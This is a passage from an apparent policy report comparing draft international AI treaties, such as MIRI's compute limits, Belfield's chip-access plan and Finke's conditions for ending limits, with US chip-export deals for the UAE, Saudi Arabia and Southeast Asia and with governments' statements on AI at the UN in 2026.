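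The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training of existing models, which affects countries that adapt foreign ones. The Polish hospital that fine-tuned its tuberculosis system on eight chips for a week would stay under every MIRI limit. The Dutch vendor that used 1,000 chips for a month would exceed the limit on further training tenfold, although EU law might not count it as the model's provider. A government that wanted to train an open-weight model in its national language could use at most about 100 chips for a month.

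A developer with more than ten chips that month would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Either country could refuse, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and better methods get more capability out of each operation. Low limits are reasonable in a treaty meant to stop progress, but in one meant only to supervise the frontier, they would burden many developers who are far from it.

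### What a host state would have to do

Article V of the MIRI draft applies to any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Suppose a university in Kenya has three servers in one building, each with eight H100s. Kenya's government would have 120 days to find the cluster, declare it and place it under monitoring. After that it would have to:

- update a register of such clusters at least every 90 days, with the type, number and location of the chips;
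- give 14 days' notice before any AI chips move, even within the country, and wait for approval;
- treat broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction;
- keep its clusters in places that inspectors can easily reach, perhaps within 12 hours of an international airport.

A university could still own its chips. If the government moved them to a larger data center, researchers could use them over the internet, much as cloud customers do now. Big commercial data centers could stay where they are. But if inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

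A country with few chips would have little to register, but the other articles would still apply to it. Article IX requires every member to assign an agency to keep in touch with researchers who work near forbidden topics and to punish those who do forbidden research. Malawi would need such an agency even if it had almost no such researchers. Requiring the agency only in countries where the research exists would be more sensible.

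Small clusters are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think that governments can easily locate a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. An appendix therefore suggests registering the largest sites on the first day, clusters of 1,000 chips by day 10, clusters of 100 by day 100, and the smallest ones in the second year. This schedule conflicts with the 120 days in Article V, but it is more realistic for a government with few inspectors.

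The draft includes a staged plan, labeled a hypothetical scenario. In the first stage, the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, they exchange confidential lists of their most consequential AI systems and the data centers that run them. Other countries take their first step at this stage by voluntarily disclosing their own large data centers, in a format the United States and China designed for their exchange. Negotiations on binding limits follow in the third stage, and the treaty itself comes in the fourth.

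### The same duties with different votes

The United States and China are the only initial members of the MIRI draft's executive council, and each has a veto. The council can add members and can amend the treaty for all parties without the other parties' ratification. Those other parties may send the council suggestions, which it can ignore, and may attend a review conference every three years. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can immediately lower the training limits for up to thirty days.

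The United States and China would also be harder to inspect. Any member may request a challenge inspection, which gives a suspected site 24 hours to let inspectors in. The whole council must approve the request, so China could block an inspection on its own territory, but Malaysia could not. The technical body must also pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments, a right no other member has.

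In return, council members pay the regular budget. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that it reflects who holds power over AI and allows the rules to be changed quickly.

A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the training limits and the 16-chip rule but divides power differently. Each member has one vote in an annual conference. A 15-member council reserves five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries elected by region. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones. All members pay on a scale based on their UN dues.

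Kenya would register the same chips under either text. The second would also give it a vote and require it to pay a small share of the regular budget, neither of which the first would do. The United States and China would be more likely to sign the first, and most other governments would presumably prefer the second. A state's duties do not have to depend on whether it has a vote, so negotiators could settle the two questions separately.

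### Access to chips as reward and threat

The MIRI agreement would normally allow sales of AI chips between members but not to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although the commentary raises the possibility of stopping that too. In a separate post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds import bans on outsiders' AI services, trade sanctions and, for forbidden projects, sabotage. Article XII of the agreement allows military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, and members agree not to retaliate against a strike that follows the rules.

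A member would also lose a lot by leaving. It must give 12 months' notice and, before it goes, hand over or disable its chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The right to withdraw would be of little use to a host state whose economy depended on data centers.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes incentives. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial work, and richer members would share costs with poorer ones and give them technical help. The team recognizes that monitoring costs burden small economies most, but none of the fifteen articles requires anyone to provide this help. A poor country would be wise to ask for such a requirement in the text, because voluntary contributions to smallpox eradication were meager.

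Belfield's plan, written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, centers on access to chips. An International AI Agency would set standards for national regulation, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA inspects and promotes civilian nuclear power. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that did not meet the agency's standards. A refused state could regain access by complying.

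The threat is credible because few countries make the chips or the equipment used to produce them: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. New chips also overtake old ones within a few years at most, so a stockpile would not protect a state for long. A country that never wanted many advanced chips would have little to do under this plan, so it would burden a country like Malawi less than the MIRI draft would.

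The plan targets what Belfield calls "compute havens", countries that would attract AI developers by leaving them unregulated, as tax havens attract money. Other governments would have reason to cut off a haven's chips, because a dangerous model trained there could hurt them and their own regulated companies would lose business to it. Belfield thinks the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might chafe if they had no adequate regulation and members limited their chip purchases.

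Belfield concedes that the arrangement could look as unfair as the nuclear treaty's division into haves and have-nots. It would also encourage smuggling, home-grown chip industries and training methods that need less computation. The larger weakness is the absence of China, since Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies. One of the two main AI-developing states would then be outside the system, and a compute haven might eventually be able to buy chips from it.

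### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Trager and colleagues (2023) would also use trade in AI products. In Scholefield and colleagues' summary of the plan, an International AI Organization would certify states that meet international standards. A certified state would license large training runs, and its cloud companies would turn away developers without a licence. The certified state would also restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

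Belfield compares this body with the UN's aviation and shipping agencies, which check whether governments regulate properly. The agency Belfield proposes would look at individual companies and data centers. The two approaches differ in degree, but the difference matters to a country with few inspectors because certification leaves most supervision to national governments.

Malawi would have to pass a law licensing training runs that nobody there could afford, or lose some of its AI trade with certified states. Passing the law would cost little, but following the trade rule could be a greater burden. If China stayed uncertified, Malawian firms might lose access to Chinese AI services, though they could still download Chinese open-weight models.

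### Cloud customers and misuse

Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a computing threshold and audit every model above it. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, member states would have to pause its development. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

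One of its clauses, which suits host states particularly well, would require cloud companies to identify their customers and, as far as they can, report how much computing each one uses. This would help a government notice a large unlicensed training run. It would be less useful against a criminal who rents a few chips to run a downloaded model, since that amount of computing looks like ordinary business, though the identity check might still help the police afterwards.

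The proposal gives power to states with a safety institute, though it gives no state extra votes. Only a handful of governments had such an institute in early 2025. The review reports a suggestion that regional institutes could support countries that lack the staff for audits. Regional institutes might also give those countries some influence over the threshold.

These drafts contain little about misuse by ordinary users. If someone in state C used an existing model to attack a hospital in state D, neither the MIRI articles nor the conditional treaty would require C to investigate. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models were not dangerous enough to need close control, and wanted people to keep benefiting from them. They also warned that limits on training would no longer be enough once merely running a model could cause catastrophic harm. Models have since become much better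 at hacking, so this omission is now more serious.

States could add rules on misuse later through a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties first and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend one for AI, and Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine possible protocols, according to Scholefield and colleagues. States that host data centers could negotiate a protocol on them while all states negotiated one on misuse. Governments might sign the general text and then avoid the more demanding protocols, as the United States did when it ratified the climate convention but not the Kyoto Protocol. To reduce that risk, Villalobos and Maas would have the original treaty name the protocols and set deadlines for negotiating them.

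### When the limits would end

A country that temporarily gives up training will want to know how long the restriction will last. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover how a single country can leave.

Finke assumes that the NATO states and China sign a limit on training computation. It would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members did not agree on conditions in time, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A government that wants to resume training would therefore have a reason to reject every proposal and then refuse the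 extension.

Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke has in mind an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to match the leaders. Companies have built a frontier data center in about four months, so a longer notice period might let the outsider overtake the members. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice and takes away the withdrawing member's chips. MIRI expects to keep outsiders from getting the chips at all, while Finke assumes that this may fail.

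Only states that sign would have a say in ending the limits. Estonia could take part because it belongs to NATO, but host states such as India and the United Arab Emirates could not. Finke considers letting a smaller group of members approve the conditions if full agreement seems unachievable. That would bring back the unequal votes of the MIRI draft.

Deploying states have a stake in whether the limit is raised, even if they don't sign, because a higher limit would allow stronger models, and open-weight versions might reach every country some months later. Finke examines one possible condition for raising it, a period without AI-related harm. Researchers counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Much of the evidence would come from the countries where people use AI. But a period without harm under the limit would not prove that stronger models were safe,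 and someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident. It would be better to ask before each increase whether host and deploying states can handle the misuse it would bring.

### How the drafts divide the duties

The table sorts the main duties by the role they affect, including where a draft does not name the role.

| Draft | AI-developing state | Supplier state | Host state | AI-deploying state |
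|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Stop large training runs and some research | Track new chips; refuse outsiders | Register and monitor clusters above 16 chips | Same research rules; little on misuse |
| Belfield | Assess risks before frontier runs | Sell advanced chips only to compliant states | Meet the agency's standards to keep buying chips | Little, unless it wants many chips |
| Trager and colleagues | License large runs | Restrict AI trade with uncertified states | Make cloud companies refuse unlicensed developers | Get certified to keep trading |
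| Scholefield and colleagues | Audit models and pause unsafe ones | Have companies report chip sales | Have cloud companies check customers and report their use | Little on misuse |
| Framework conventions | General duties, then protocols | Same | Same | Same |
| Finke | Stay under the training limit until members raise it | Nothing separate | Same training limit | Same training limit |

Most of the drafts set the same rules for all members, but in practice a rule about clusters binds only the states that host them, much as the Montreal Protocol's production limits fell on states with factories. The MIRI draft makes one explicit exception, allowing lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites such as military data centers. It acknowledges that other members might find this unfair.

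There is less evidence that drafts use votes to separate states, because only the two MIRI-related texts specify voting in any detail. Drafts more often separate states by limiting access. MIRI and Belfield would withhold chips, and Trager and colleagues would restrict trade in AI products. Drafts rarely distinguish states by income, apart from the companion text's UN-based dues and MIRI's promise of help for poorer members.

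### What governments have begun to agree

Governments have started with much weaker commitments. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

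A treaty could reuse parts of the accord, since several of the drafts also include audits of developers. But the accord is between one government and companies, so it gives other countries no duties and no right to see the auditors' findings. It also does not bind China's developers.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on November 30, 2026, to be negotiated while Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). The proposal does not yet specify which states would owe which duties.

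The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia. Estonia is represented only through the European Union, and Malawi only through the African Union. Host states such as Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are not members, so Britain would have to invite them if the compact is to cover hosting.

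## What host states have promised in exchange for AI chips

Several of the draft treaties would deny chips to states that break the rules. The US government already uses chips this way without a treaty. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so the government can decide which countries get them. Since 2025, it has asked some host states for promises in exchange for chips. Those promises are the best available evidence of which duties a host state will accept and what it will expect in return.

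The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the export rules. The rules cover chips made in the United States and also those made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology.

### Caps for most of the world

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen places, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could keep buying AI chips mostly without licences. BIS would normally refuse to license sales to China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, would face a cap on chip purchases.

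BIS chose the eighteen based on whether their governments guarded against diversion and whether their firms would use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. It did not choose them by income or role in AI, and Estonia, a NATO member, would have had the same cap as Malawi.

The cap used a unit called total processing performance. To get a chip's score, BIS multiplies the trillions of operations it can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. Each capped country could have 790 million units in total through 2027:

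790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

There were several ways to get more:

- A single buyer could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.
- A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could have its country's cap raised, at most to double.
- An approved data-center operator from a capped country could hold 40,000 H100s' worth per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. These chips did not count against the country's cap.
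- An approved operator from the United States or a favored country could build almost anywhere, but could put only 25 percent of its computing outside the favored group and 7 percent in any one country there. American operators had to keep at least half of theirs at home.

BIS set the chip allowances for operators from capped countries about a year behind the cluster sizes it expected frontier developers to need. Those countries could therefore host large data centers and train less advanced models, while frontier training stayed in the United States and the favored countries. The United States, as a chip supplier, thus assigned other states different roles in AI without their agreement.

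The cap may have been too loose for that purpose. A country that put its 50,000 H100s in one place could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months, and the same rule controlled exports of a closed model's weights starting at that size.

Exporters were supposed to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Chip companies and allied governments had protested the rule. BIS formally repealed most of it only in November 2026. Because the caps were never applied to any country, they show what one American administration wanted from host states but very little about what host states would accept.

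### The approvals for G42 and Humain

The Trump administration turned to individual deals, beginning with the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that it had approved chip exports to G42, a state-linked company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, a government-backed company in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

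A GB300 does 16-bit arithmetic about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so 35,000 of them equal roughly 88,000 H100s. One company therefore got more than the old rule's basic cap would have allowed an entire country. The quantity was not especially generous compared with the limit for the old rule's approved operators, which is the better comparison. They could have held the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s per country by the end of 2025. Unlike the company, those operators would have had to meet public security guidelines.

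G42 and Humain have to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not spell out. It said BIS was still discussing them with the companies and would monitor compliance, so some details may not have been settled when the approvals were announced. The announcement omits the most important terms: who may rent the machines, whether American inspectors may enter the buildings, and what the penalties for violations would be. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) favors more exports to the Gulf to keep the United States ahead of China in total computing, but even it calls the conditions a "vague mandate" and recommends that the government publish them.

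An approval also sets only a maximum, and does not prove that any chips arrived. Business Recorder put the price of 35,000 chips at about $1 billion. On the day of the announcement, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the approval covered about 6 percent of that number. Some American-owned chips were already in the region. That November, Microsoft said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in the Emirates.

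The United States has published more about its terms for China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip sales to China with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. An outside laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely. The November statement contains nothing this specific about what Humain promised.

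### The Emirati deal as an exchange

The fullest bargain is the one with the Emirates, which developed in stages.

| Date | From the United States | From the Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A framework for cooperation on AI and chips | A promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure |
| November 2025 | Approval for G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting terms for G42, unpublished |
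| July 2026 | AI chips without licences for the government and listed companies; easier access to military and space goods | The investment promise again, and a commitment to prevent diversion |
| April 6, 2027 | Continued approval for G42 and Core42 | The two firms become American companies, or apply again |

The July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), is the most detailed public document. It moved the country into a group of close partners, and *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE was the first Arab state to join. Government agencies can get AI chips without a licence, but government-owned companies can do so only if they are on a list. The list has two Emirati firms, G42 and its cloud business Core42. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that it also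 has American companies, including Amazon, Apple and xAI. Any other buyer in the country still needs a licence.

Part of what the Emirates gave had nothing to do with AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the new status by the country's military partnership with the United States, including its support during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. Saudi Arabia did not get the same status, so its companies still need licences. The two countries' chip companies had received identical approvals eight months earlier, so better-guarded data centers are unlikely to explain the difference.

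The most demanding term requires G42 and Core42 to become US companies by April 6, 2027, or go through the application process to keep their approval. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* adds that the approval expires automatically that day unless BIS announces otherwise. Few treaties would require a state to let its leading AI firms change nationality. The term suits the United States because American law is easier to enforce against an American company than against a foreign one.

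The deal's limits on who may use the chips are much easier to enforce than its investment promise. An approved firm that passed chips to a forbidden user would violate American export law, which still applies to every company on the list, and BIS could remove it from the list. BIS also works with the local authorities and keeps an export control officer in the Emirates who can look for violations. The July announcement gives no amount, deadline or penalty for the promised investment.

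If the United States went back on the deal, the Emirates would have no court to go to. BIS made the July rule without asking for public comment and could reverse it in the same way. The Emirates could stop investing, and it already has over $1 trillion in the United States, by BIS's figure.

American companies have expensive chips in Abu Dhabi, and Emirati investors have expensive assets in America, so both sides would lose from a quarrel. But the chips, unlike most of the investments, go out of date within a few years, so the Emirates will keep needing American approval for new ones. This gives the United States more leverage as long as nobody else sells comparable chips.

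### New licences for Southeast Asia and Brazil

The United States then turned its attention to host states that had made no such deal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, targets the gap in older controls that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they were barred from buying.

Under the first main provision of the BIS interim final rule, an exporter needs a licence to send AI chips to any data center that it knows will supply a lot of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The cutoff is 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). This is about 760 H100s. If training methods become six times more efficient each year, that many chips could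 in four months reproduce a model that took 10^26 operations two years earlier, so the cutoff is low enough to matter. Data centers that work as one network count together toward it. An operator that takes on such customers after the sale must get a licence itself. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

A second provision requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporters file reports. A Malaysian operator therefore needs a licence for chips that an American operator in Malaysia can import without one. Under a treaty, a host state's duties would normally cover both operators.

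Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may penalize them with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the export system. This closely resembles the duty of due diligence in international law, except that one government defines the wrongdoing, decides whether another has done enough about it, and chooses the penalty.

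Malaysia's government said on November 12 that it was considering a law to supervise data centers and the use of advanced chips, according to 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. This was three days before BIS released the rule, when the press was already reporting that tighter controls were coming. The timing suggests that American pressure played a part, though Malaysia has its own reasons to want to know what its data centers are used for. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the controls to reduce demand for AI computing across the region.

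The table compares the arrangements in effect. BIS oversees all of them.

| Arrangement | Chips | Who may have or use them | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s each | Unknown beyond the two buyers | Not published with the approvals |
| Chinese buyers, January 2026 | At most half of US volume for the product | Customers that the buyer has screened | Published, with laboratory checks |
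| Emirates, July 2026 | Set by each firm's entry on the list | Government and listed firms | Partly published |
| Five higher-risk countries, November 2026 | Licence by licence | American firms exempt, with reports | Rule published; each licence has its own terms |

### Export packages, Pax Silica and China

The United States also has two broader schemes. One is the American AI exports program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. It invites groups of American companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models, security and applications. The government can support a package with loans and guarantees. The order puts its conditions on the companies, which must follow export controls, and sets no common list of duties for the countries that buy.

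Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a declaration by the United States and partner countries about securing the supply of minerals, chips and AI equipment. The Emirates joined in January 2026. The declaration sets out shared aims but does not allot chips. Singapore had signed it but is still one of the five countries that need new licences under the later controls.

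China has less to bargain with than the United States. Huawei sells AI chips abroad, but it produces far less computing power than Nvidia, and Chinese developers also want those chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. China's more important offer is its open-weight models, which a host can download without promising anything about its data centers. A host that objects to American terms can therefore get good models from China more easily than the chips to run them.

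### How these bargains differ from a treaty

The United States accepts no limits on its own developers, so the deals lack the kind of reciprocity that matters for a role-based treaty. It offers access to AI chips in return, and its companies earn money by supplying them.

The duties also protect a narrower set of people. The terms the United States has published are mostly meant to keep computing away from China and other embargoed countries. If the gang from the earlier example rented chips in Abu Dhabi to attack a hospital in state D, those terms would not oblige the Emirates to warn D or help D's investigators. Checking where a customer has its headquarters would not catch the gang if it used a company registered in a friendly country. The unpublished terms for G42 might include better checks, but D cannot rely on terms it has not seen.

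Some secrecy is justified, because a full description of a data center's defenses would help thieves. But hiding the duties themselves goes too far, because it keeps other host states from knowing whether they are getting a fair offer and neighbors from knowing whether a government is keeping its word. An AI treaty could make the duties public and keep the security plans confidential, as aviation does with sensitive security information.

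The terms also change often. Between January 2025 and November 2026 the United States issued worldwide caps, dropped them, approved sales company by company, freed one country from most licensing and imposed new licences on five others. Some of these changes were sensible corrections. But a data center takes years to pay for itself, and a government that passes a hosting law to satisfy American rules may see those rules change before the law takes effect. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that issuing the November rule in "interim final" form let the department skip much of the normal process. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than to the bureau itself. A treaty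 would be slower to change, which is a real drawback when a computing threshold can go out of date in a year or two.

Poor states hardly appear in these bargains. Malawi has no investment fund to build data centers in America and no military help to offer against Iran, and $1 billion worth of chips would cost around a tenth of its annual GDP. Under the current rules, most buyers there need no licence, and Malawi has no duties and gets no assistance. If smugglers began to use Malawi, the Commerce Secretary could add it to the list of higher-risk countries, and it would then have to police a trade that had never earned it anything. A treaty that paid for Malawi's inspectors beforehand would be cheaper for everyone, but no single supplier has much reason to offer that while Malawi buys so few chips.

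### Payment or pressure

On one reading, the record is good news for a role-based treaty because it suggests that host states will accept duties the leading AI powers do not share, even though they are expected to resent them. In exchange for chips it badly wanted, the Emirates promised to prevent diversion, accepted an American export officer on its territory, and agreed to a deadline for its two main AI firms to become American. Host states could also agree to a register of data centers and identity checks on customers in return for chips.

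On a less hopeful reading, the deals reflect one supplier's bargaining power. The Emirates could not have bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips from anyone else. Malaysia and its neighbors got nothing new in November 2026 and face penalties if they do not cooperate. Agreement under those conditions is weak evidence of what states would accept in a negotiation among equals, and it might not outlast the supplier's advantage.

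The second reading explains more of the record, including the Southeast Asian rules, which the first does not explain, and the weight the United States gave to help against Iran. On either reading, a state that wants many chips will accept supervision to get them. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement relies on the same fact, but several supplier states would apply a common standard. A host would then have even fewer alternative suppliers, but it would at least know the rules.

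The published terms of these deals include no duties toward third countries, so they don't show whether hosts would agree to duties such as warning a foreign hospital or shutting down a customer at another country's request. The duties they do include will be tested on April 6, 2027, the deadline for G42 and Core42 to become American companies. If the companies meet it, the Emirates will have made a major concession for its chips. If they miss it and BIS extends their approval anyway, other host states will learn that the terms are less strict than they appear.

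## What governments outside the frontier say and build

The Emirates accepted close American supervision in return for chips. The United States has offered most governments nothing comparable, so a treaty that classed them as AI-deploying states would have to win them over some other way. Many of them described what they want at the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) counts 128 of 194 statements that mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. The speakers were not responding to a proposal for separate duties by role, so we can only infer how they would likely react to one.

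### Objections at the UN

India came closest to rejecting outright a treaty class for states that only deploy AI. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, quote foreign minister S. Jaishankar defending each nation's right to shape its AI ecosystem "with the development of its own models". IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to choose which models to develop instead of following a single path. He did not claim a right to train models of unlimited size. India could build its own speech-recognition model for Tamil without coming near a limit on frontier training, though a rival to the best American model would come near it.

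Pakistan accepts more of the case for limits. At the Security Council on September 23, foreign minister Ishaq Dar said that humans must stay in control of the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities. He also warned that efforts to pace the frontier should not become a new form of "gatekeeping". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his argument that if a few states set the pace while restrictions hold others back, existing divides will grow and a safety agenda could turn into technological exclusion. This complaint would easily apply to the MIRI draft, which gives the United States and China vetoes. Dar might accept a limit that Pakistan had helped to set and that bound the United States and China first.

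Nigeria and Argentina object to treating AI mainly as a danger. Vice President Kashim Shettima, reading President Bola Tinubu's statement, refused to surrender Nigeria's technological future "to paranoia". President Javier Milei promised that Argentina would not regulate preemptively, and would offer tax incentives and limited liability for companies that use AI agents. His promises come close to advertising Argentina as what Belfield calls a compute haven.

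Nigeria is also a reason not to read too much into speeches, because Schwab and colleagues found it among the countries drafting demanding rules for AI providers. Leaders at the General Assembly speak partly to voters at home, and they risk little by making a firm statement. In a closed negotiation, the same governments might trade their objections for money, chips or a seat on a council.

Smaller states mostly asked for a say. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted every state to have the opportunity to shape the rules. IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Malaysia, which hosts data centers. The country's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, said that the Global South could not simply become a destination for data centers while others made the decisions. He also objected to supplying the water, energy and land while the main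 profits went elsewhere. Less than two months later, the United States imposed its new chip licences on Malaysia.

Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, urged countries to move faster toward a UN convention on AI. Such a convention could still give the same duties to states that develop AI and states that deploy it.

The United States may be a bigger obstacle than any of these governments. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) reports that he also rejected a pause, and that Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls. The United States has accepted a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, but if it refuses anything broader, there will be no training limit for the other states to object to.

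In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The vote is good evidence that most states want the UN to deal with AI, but the panel can only give advice, so support for it is weak evidence that they would accept treaty duties.

### The Call for Control

On September 21, Finland and Norway launched an appeal with 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks for different things from different actors:

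- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross "capability thresholds".

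The testing would apply to companies that build frontier models, so AI-developing states would do most of the enforcement, whatever their wealth. The Call doesn't otherwise divide states into classes. It also says that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, a concern Dar raised two days later.

Countries outside Europe also signed, including Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and two important host states, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after the launch. The United States and China were not among them (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026). India, Pakistan, Nigeria and Argentina were not on the launch list either.

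France, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland, which all have national AI programs of some size, did not sign either. Canada and Germany also have AI developers and did sign, so having domestic models does not by itself keep a state from joining such appeals. France chaired the Security Council meeting on frontier risk that same week, so its absence can't mean that it was indifferent. Some leaders may have been asked late.

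In Paris on November 9, governments, researchers and companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. Teige (2026) writes in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that the declaration puts a particular obligation on the people who build the models. Role-based differentiation rests on this principle, which so far exists only as a pledge.

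### What national programs have built

A state's spending is better evidence than its speeches of whether it intends to remain a deployer. Many governments now fund sovereign AI, meaning national programs to build or control models, data and computing instead of relying on foreign suppliers.

To compare these programs, it helps to estimate how much computation their models took to train. A common approximation is:

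operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a short piece of text), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The Swiss model Apertus has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Its developers report 6.7 × 10^24.

The table lists one well-documented model from each country. Most date from 2025 or early 2026, and some of these countries probably have stronger ones by now.

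| Country | Money | Chips | Model | Training operations | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | About $1.2 billion over five years | Over 38,000 in a subsidized pool | Sarvam 105B, 2026 | About 7 × 10^23 | From scratch |
| South Korea | About $380 million for a national model contest | Over 260,000 planned, some 50,000 of them for the government | K-EXAONE, from LG | 1.5 × 10^24 | From scratch |
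| United Arab Emirates | State-linked funds and companies | Up to 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 | K2-V2, 2025 | About 5 × 10^24 | From scratch |
| Saudi Arabia | The state's Public Investment Fund, through Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s approved for Humain | ALLaM 34B, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear; earlier versions built on Meta's Llama 2 |
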